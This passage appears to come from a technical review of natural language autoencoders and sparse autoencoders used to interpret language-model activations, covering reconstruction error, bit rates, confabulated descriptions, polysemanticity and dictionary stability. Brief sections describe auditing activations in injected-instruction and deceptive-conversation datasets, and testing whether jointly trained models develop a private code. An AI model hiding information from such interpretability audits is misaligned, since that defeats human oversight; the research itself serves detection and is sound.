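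The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those with a lower squared reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier writing style. In early experiments without the supervised stage, the descriptions became garbled in some runs while the reconstruction kept improving.

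The finished NLAs for three Claude models explain 60% to 80% of the variance, with descriptions of under 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released NLAs for four open models. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released verbalizers produce 130 tokens on average and at most 150.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four open models, a description of 130 tokens from its vocabulary takes at most about 2,200 bits. If the descriptions are as predictable as ordinary text, at 3.3 to 4.9 bits per token, they take 430 to 640 bits. The error is about 25% of the variance.

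The scaling law for Gemma 2 9B gives the same 25% error for an SAE with 131,072 entries, about 60 of them active. Identifying the active entries takes about 750 bits, and adding a 7-bit weight for each brings the total to about 1,170. The written description may take only about half as many bits as this SAE code. The two figures come from different models, though both have 3,584-dimensional activations, and only the NLA figure is for activations of length one.

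The NLA's decoder is much larger, however. Its reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B contains 20 layers of the original model, roughly five billion parameters, compared with about 470 million in the Gemma dictionary. The reconstructor can also recompute part of an activation from any text the verbalizer copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted sentences from the context word for word, but the training contexts were too long to copy in full.

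### Which words and which positions carry the information

Two language models trained together might develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that the reconstructor uses but a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French, and found that the variance explained fell only slightly. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences, which removes content, reduced it substantially. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Since the exact wording makes little difference, many of the 430 to 640 bits are wasted, and a better code could probably leave them out.

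When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the context increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. A description might name the wrong historical source for a passage about Korean history and still help the reconstructor find roughly the right direction. These differences were clear only on average, so the reconstruction error is a poor check on any single claim.

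Torrielli and colleagues asked which positions in a transcript give useful descriptions of a model's activations. They generated about 4.7 million descriptions, and a language model judged whether each was about the threat an auditor would be looking for. In one dataset, an attacker had inserted instructions into a user's message. Descriptions of activations inside the inserted text were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the threat as descriptions of activations elsewhere.

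A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat was enough to find good positions. On three of four datasets, describing the top 5% of positions found the threat at least 95.8% as often as describing every position. On the fourth, which contains lies spread over whole conversations, the figure was 81%. SAE papers report error averaged over all tokens, so most of the weight goes to positions that matter little for a particular audit.

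### Better reconstruction does not always mean a better explanation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that variance explained compares vectors rather than claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained natural language autoencoders on three open models and explained about 75% of the variance. A judge given only the autoencoders' descriptions answered questions about the source text with 78% to 84% accuracy. But another judge, also given the source text, found that 78% to 84% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or false.

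The share of bad claims and the reconstruction quality both rose during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant share of bad claims in their Claude NLAs, so the rise may depend on the model or on how one counts claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) similarly found that reconstruction can improve while usefulness declines. They followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating a book excerpt or identifying the method behind a maths answer. They suggest that training replaces details that help reconstruction only a little with details that help it more.

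Lek and colleagues show that a description can convey information about an activation without reducing squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four and so conveys one bit. But the remaining two still average to (0, 0), as all four did, so the best guess has the same squared error with or without the description. In general, a description reduces squared error only if the activations that fit it have a different average from the full set.

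They therefore tried a different training signal. The reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy of (1, 0) might be equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the description "horizontal" shows that (1, 0) is correct. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller increase in bad claims.

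### SAEs with the same squared error but different readouts

SAEs have a similar problem. Researchers often train a linear readout, or probe, to predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks how well such readouts still work when trained on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations.

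Let the rows of a matrix X be n activations, and let y be a list of n target values. The predictions of the best linear readout, with a penalty λ on large weights, are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

If X̂ contains the reconstructions, the readout distortion is

‖K_X − K_X̂‖² / ‖K_X‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the numbers in a matrix. It measures how much the predictions change, averaged over all possible targets.

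Two SAEs can have the same squared error but change the predictions for particular targets by different amounts. For example, one SAE might reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another might reconstruct them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active entry per activation. With λ = 0.5, the squared change in predictions under the first SAE is 0.037 for a target that picks out the first activation and zero for a target that picks out the second. The other SAE does the reverse.

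The measures can differ much more than this. If a decoder flips the sign of every coordinate, the squared error is four times the activation's squared length, but the readout distortion is zero because a new readout can flip the signs of its weights to match. The rest of the language model can't adjust this way, so the flip would probably ruin its predictions. Conversely, an error in coordinates that later layers don't use would increase the squared error without affecting perplexity.

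Readout distortion also gives less weight to directions of very high variance than squared error does. Leaving out a principal direction with variance s adds s to the squared error, but only (s/(s + λ))² to the unnormalised readout distortion. With λ = 1, leaving out a direction of variance 100 adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out one of variance 1, but only about four times as much readout distortion.

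Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations after block 8, each SAE with 16,384 entries and about 32 active. One SAE in each pair minimised squared error alone, and the other also minimised an estimate of the readout distortion. The table compares the second kind with the first and includes one more pair, trained on Pythia-160M.

| Measure | Change from adding the readout term |
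|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.06% to 0.3% lower |
| Readout distortion | 10.6% to 11.4% lower |
| Shift in GPT-2's next-token predictions on ordinary text | about 1% to 2.6% lower |
| GPT-2's accuracy at choosing between two names | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Concept detection from up to five entries (Pythia-160M) | slightly worse |

The two kinds of SAE have nearly the same squared error. Adding the readout term clearly improves readouts and slightly improves GPT-2's average predictions. Deshpande measured the shift in predictions by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. But the readout term makes GPT-2 worse at the name task, which requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The original GPT-2 gets 99.7% of these prompts right. Even perplexity can therefore miss damage to a specific ability, because it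 averages over ordinary text.

The new SAE's readouts were clearly better on 67% to 69% of random targets and clearly worse on about 9% to 10%. Giving the readout term eight times as much weight reduced readout distortion by 24% but raised squared error by 7%. An SAE at the squared-error limit could therefore still have much room to improve its readouts, though improving them might move it away from that limit.

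### What a fair comparison with SAEs would need

The published codes differ in almost every respect that affects the rate.

| Code | Model and layer | Frozen model | Uses earlier tokens | Bits per activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 25,000 entries | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | yes | no | about 1,100 | 7% of variance |
| Learned codec | GPT-2 small, block 3 | no | yes | 156 | perplexity unchanged |
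| SAE, 131,072 entries | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | yes | no | about 1,170 (estimate) | 25% of variance |
| NLA | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | yes | no | 430 to 640 (estimate) | about 25% of variance, at length one |

The two GPT-2 rows do not show that SAEs waste six-sevenths of their bits. A fair test would use the same frozen activations and the same measure of error for both codes, preferably several measures, since one can improve while another gets worse. It would also give both codes the same access to earlier tokens. Either the codec would encode each activation alone, or the SAE's coder could also use earlier tokens to predict which entries will be active, which would shorten its code without changing the reconstructions.

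The comparison should also use the best code for the SAE's entries and weights, which would probably take fewer than 1,100 bits. Decoder size matters too, because a decoder with billions of parameters can supply knowledge that the code would have to include if the decoder were a dictionary.

No one appears to have published such a test, although much of it would be straightforward. One could freeze GPT-2, train a codec like de Andrade and colleagues' on single activations with squared error as the distortion, and plot its error against bits alongside that of SAEs with rounded weights. If the codec needed far fewer bits at the same error, the activations would have structure that current SAE codes don't exploit. A better dictionary might not be able to exploit it either, because it might be structure that no sparse sum can represent efficiently. If the codec did no better, the result would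 be harder to interpret, because learned codecs can fall well short of the best possible rate, as happened in the GPT-2 experiments.

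## What it costs to require one concept per dictionary entry

SAE training rewards low error and sparsity, but it doesn't require each entry to stand for one concept. An entry is monosemantic if it stands for a single concept and polysemantic if it stands for a mixture of several. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) ask how much requiring every entry to be monosemantic increases the error or the number of active entries.

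### Polysemanticity as a third quantity

Their rate R is the mean number of active entries, so it is k rather than a number of bits. Their distortion D is the mean squared error. To define polysemanticity, they assume a known list of true concept directions v₁, v₂, … and compare each dictionary entry with the closest one. For a dictionary with entries d₁, …, dₙ,

P = average over i of (1 − the largest cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ) over all j).

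An entry that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to P, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. P would be 0 even if all the entries pointed along the same concept, because it doesn't measure how many concepts the dictionary has found.

The function R*(D, P) is the smallest mean number of active entries among dictionaries whose error is at most D and whose polysemanticity is at most P. Mencattini and colleagues prove that R* never falls as P decreases, because a tighter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, and the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower. R* may stay the same, so the theorem doesn't show that requiring monosemantic entries always raises the mean number of active entries needed. The proof also doesn't depend on what P limits, so the same result would hold if P limited training time instead.

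### Why error and active entries add up to a constant

Calculating the penalty for requiring one concept per entry takes stronger assumptions. The concepts must be perpendicular vectors of length one, each either absent or present with a strength of exactly 1. Every dictionary entry must be a sum of whole concepts, and the SAE must have no offsets.

Suppose an activation contains five concepts and a monosemantic dictionary reconstructs three of them. It uses three active entries, and each of the two missing concepts adds 1 to the squared error. The error and the number of active entries therefore add up to five, the number of concepts present. The same holds for every activation, so on average

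D + R = mean number of concepts present.

This assumes that the encoder never activates an entry for an absent concept, or two entries for the same concept, but either mistake would only make the dictionary worse. With n entries, the error is lowest when the dictionary covers the n most common concepts, and it then equals the sum of the frequencies of all the others.

A polysemantic dictionary can do better than this law because one active entry can remove two units of error. Mencattini and colleagues derive a "rate tax" from this difference. If the best polysemantic dictionary uses k active entries, a monosemantic one needs more than k to reach the same error. However, their theorem assumes that no monosemantic dictionary with k or fewer active entries reaches that error, which is equivalent to its conclusion. The informative part is the size of the tax, which comes from the law.

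### Three concepts and two entries

The smallest interesting case has three concepts, A, B and C, and a dictionary with only two entries, which can both be active at once. Suppose A is present in 30% of activations, B in 25% and C in 30%, and C always occurs alone. The best monosemantic dictionary has one entry for A and one for C. It misses B every time, so its error is 0.25, and it uses 0.6 active entries on average.

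The alternative is to replace the entry for A with a merged entry that adds A + B when both are present. This removes one unit of error whenever A and B occur together and adds one whenever A occurs without B, so the merged entry lowers the error if B accompanies A more than half the time.

| Dictionary | A and B together in 20% of activations | A and B together in 10% of activations |
|---|---|---|
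| A and C | error 0.25, 0.6 active | error 0.25, 0.6 active |
| A + B and C | error 0.15, 0.5 active | error 0.35, 0.4 active |

In the first column, the merged dictionary has a lower error and fewer active entries, and its polysemanticity is 0.25. It also takes fewer bits, about 1.60 instead of 1.76, if the sender codes each entry separately. The merged dictionary is the best one of its size, so its polysemanticity is not the result of a training failure.

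An encoder without offsets couldn't limit the merged entry to activations that contain both concepts, because the entry would also respond to either one alone. If the entry can take any weight, it reconstructs half of A or B when only one is present, leaving an error of 0.5. The error in the second column then falls to 0.175, below that of the monosemantic dictionary, but the mean number of active entries rises to 0.75. Merging concepts may therefore benefit real SAEs, whose weights can vary, more than it does in the model.

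Mencattini and colleagues stress that whether merging two concepts, A and B, is worthwhile depends on how often they occur together, not on their correlation. If A is present 70% of the time and B 60%, independently, merging is worthwhile even though they are uncorrelated. If A is present 10% of the time and B 4%, always with A, their correlation is about 0.61 but merging isn't worthwhile. Rare concepts, though, must be strongly correlated for B to accompany A more than half the time.

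### The sweep on artificial activations

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations made from 20 concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present on average. They varied k from 1 to 8, along with the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. As they permitted less polysemanticity, the tradeoff between error and the number of active entries got worse.

A lower limit leaves fewer trained SAEs to choose from, so the direction of this change was certain in advance and only its size is informative. The law above doesn't apply because twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions. Mixing concepts may therefore help because the directions overlap rather than because the concepts occur together. If the concepts occur independently, only about 12% of these activations contain two or more.

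A smaller run more directly shows the pressure to mix concepts. Training started with three nearly monosemantic entries for four concepts in two dimensions and turned them into mixtures. The error fell below the lowest that a monosemantic dictionary could reach with the same number of active entries.

### An audit of interpretability metrics

No one knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers judge dictionary entries by proxy metrics. SAEBench includes several, and Mencattini and colleagues propose testing them against their theorem.

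They compare pairs of trained SAEs in which the first has fewer active entries, less error, or both, and is no worse on either. They argue that the first is under a tighter budget and should therefore be more polysemantic. A faithful metric would never rate the first as less polysemantic, and a random one would do so half the time. The table gives the share of pairs in the "wrong" order for five of the nine metrics, using SAEs trained on Gemma activations.

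| Metric | What it tests | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | whether a language model's descriptions predict where entries are active | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | whether switching off entries removes chosen knowledge | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | whether specific entries take over part of a general one | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | whether several entries share one concept | 44% | 41% |
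| Sparse probing | whether a few entries can detect a given concept | 35% | 71% |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity and that automated interpretation is the most misaligned.

This doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns the best value that any dictionary can achieve within a budget. Two trained SAEs need not reach that value. The three-concept example shows this with the exact P. If we change the second entry of the dictionary for A and C so that it adds B + C whenever C is present, the number of active entries stays at 0.6, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.55, and P rises from 0 to 0.25. The original dictionary has lower error and is less polysemantic, so under the audit, this pair would count as a failure of P itself.

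The theorem doesn't provide any other way to rank metrics either. It holds for every third quantity, so it would hold both for a metric that orders every pair correctly and for the same metric with its sign reversed, which orders every pair wrongly.

The 89% figure does show that SAEs with lower error and fewer active entries usually had entries that were easier to describe. Within one design and width, error normally falls as k rises, so few pairs would qualify for the comparison. Most of the pairs probably differ in width or training, and a wider or better-trained dictionary could easily improve all three at once.

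Another result gives reason to distrust automated interpretation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose entries had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The constraint still leaves considerable room to learn, because an entry that starts perpendicular to a concept can turn until its cosine similarity with it is 0.6, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically reaches only about 0.02. Even so, if unconstrained training makes the directions more meaningful, the interpretation score barely reflects it.

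### Too few active entries give the wrong dictionary

The dictionary in the three-concept example has fewer entries than concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that mixing concepts in one entry also lowers reconstruction error when a dictionary has enough entries but is allowed to activate too few of them at once.

In the simplest case, one concept occurs alone in 40% of activations and together with a second concept in another 40%, and the dictionary may use only one entry per activation. Two monosemantic entries, one for each concept, leave an error of 0.4 because one concept is missing whenever both are present. Turning the first entry partway towards the second concept reduces the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one entry for the first concept and one for the pair has no error.

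The proof of the general version assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that the SAE has no offsets. If some activations contain more than k concepts, the dictionary of true concepts isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from that dictionary will move away from it.

Their main experiment uses 50 perpendicular concepts, of which 11 are present on average.

- With k = 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, and the dictionary of true concepts had an error of 4.88. Every entry in the trained SAE was a mixture.
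- With k = 11, the SAE learned the true concepts exactly.
- With k = 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others.

If all concepts have the same fixed strength, the law D + R predicts an error of about 11 − 5 = 6 for the true dictionary at k = 5. The measured error, 4.88, is lower, presumably because concept strengths varied and the encoder kept the strongest ones.

Starting training at k = 20 and lowering it to 11 still gave the correct dictionary. Starting at k = 2 and raising it to 11 left many entries wrong, so a dictionary that has learned mixtures may not recover when k is raised.

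In a smaller experiment, the mixtures followed the correlations between concepts. Each entry included a positive share of positively correlated concepts, a negative share of negatively correlated ones, and none of uncorrelated ones. An entry for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. The theorem doesn't predict the negative shares, because without offsets any two concepts that sometimes occur together favour positive mixing. The negative shares probably appear because the trained SAEs do have an offset. It can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so an entry only has to correct for how much more or less common that concept is when the entry is active. If so, Mencattini and colleagues' claim that correlation doesn't matter depends partly on their leaving out offsets.

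Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right k in real models by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of entries. Entries that mix concepts point in more similar directions when they share a concept, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the true k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active entries, and sparse probing also worked best at roughly that number. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have fewer than 100 active entries.

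The curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out a low k (the number of active entries) than at choosing a precise one. The method also assumes that concepts are linear directions. But if the estimate of 200 active entries is roughly right, most published comparisons at 32 or 64 fall in the range where a dictionary that mixes concepts can have a lower error than a correct one.

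### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Even with a suitable k, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that runs training a 131,000-entry dictionary on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity.

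The entries that change may matter less than this figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initialization. They counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

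The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. This suggests that the SAEs found the same region and divided it up differently. The region isn't small. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable entries.

In some models, the most important entries are especially unstable. Delisle and Tan found that on average 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This happened because each SAE built its model's dominant direction from a different set of entries. Routing that direction around the SAE both lowered the error and raised the share of top entries that matched, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

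Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove an impossibility result that concerns a single dictionary. They show that even if every run learned the same dictionary, the error might not determine which entries are active. Take four entries in a plane:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.89, 0.45) and d = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (3, 3) equals 3a + 3b and also about 2.24c + 2.24d. Both codes use two entries and leave no error, but they share no entries. The theorem extends this construction to any k ≥ 2. It shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that trained dictionaries behave this way, and the one in the proof is artificial, with all its entries confined to k dimensions.

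Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the entries, if they meet three conditions:

- The error is small on practically every activation.
- The entries that are active on any two activations are close to perpendicular to one another.
- The entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations, with sufficiently varied weights.

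As the error goes to zero with everything else fixed, the differences between the two SAEs also go to zero. When the researchers later checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found that their original condition on the weights was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The experiments on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 entries and k = 40, show how far real SAEs are from this ideal. AbsTopK allows negative weights. The second design adds a penalty that pushes active entries towards being perpendicular, and the third also replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one.

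| Design | Squared error | Similarity of matched entries between runs | Overlap of active entries between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The design with the lowest error had the least stable dictionary, including on a vision model. But on artificial activations built from random directions, the five-step encoder reduced the error to 0.001, and the dictionaries from different runs matched almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations.

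### What a low error can show about an explanation

A low reconstruction error shows that the entries active on a typical activation can be combined to approximate it. It is much weaker evidence that each entry stands for a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 concepts, with an average of 20 present in each activation. Some concepts were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7% to 9%.

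A dictionary can leave out rare concepts with almost no increase in error. In this experiment, the rarest 57% of concepts account for only about 1.4% of all occurrences, so a dictionary with an error of 2% could be missing more than half of the concepts.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without more error or more active entries requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimiser. This is true only of an SAE that is already the best possible for its error and sparsity. The four designs in the comparison had the same data, the same target sparsity and about the same error, yet one recovered at least four times as many concepts as the others.

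Agreement between runs is evidence that a dictionary doesn't just reflect its starting point, but it can't show that the entries are correct. In the three-concept example, the merged dictionary is the best of its size when A and B usually occur together, so every successful run would find it even though it mixes concepts.

A dictionary can have high error even when its entries are correct. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, the dictionary of true concepts looked much worse than the trained one at k = 5 only because it was allowed too few active entries. If researchers compare dictionaries at a fixed low k, the dictionary that mixes concepts most effectively may come closest to the theoretical limit.
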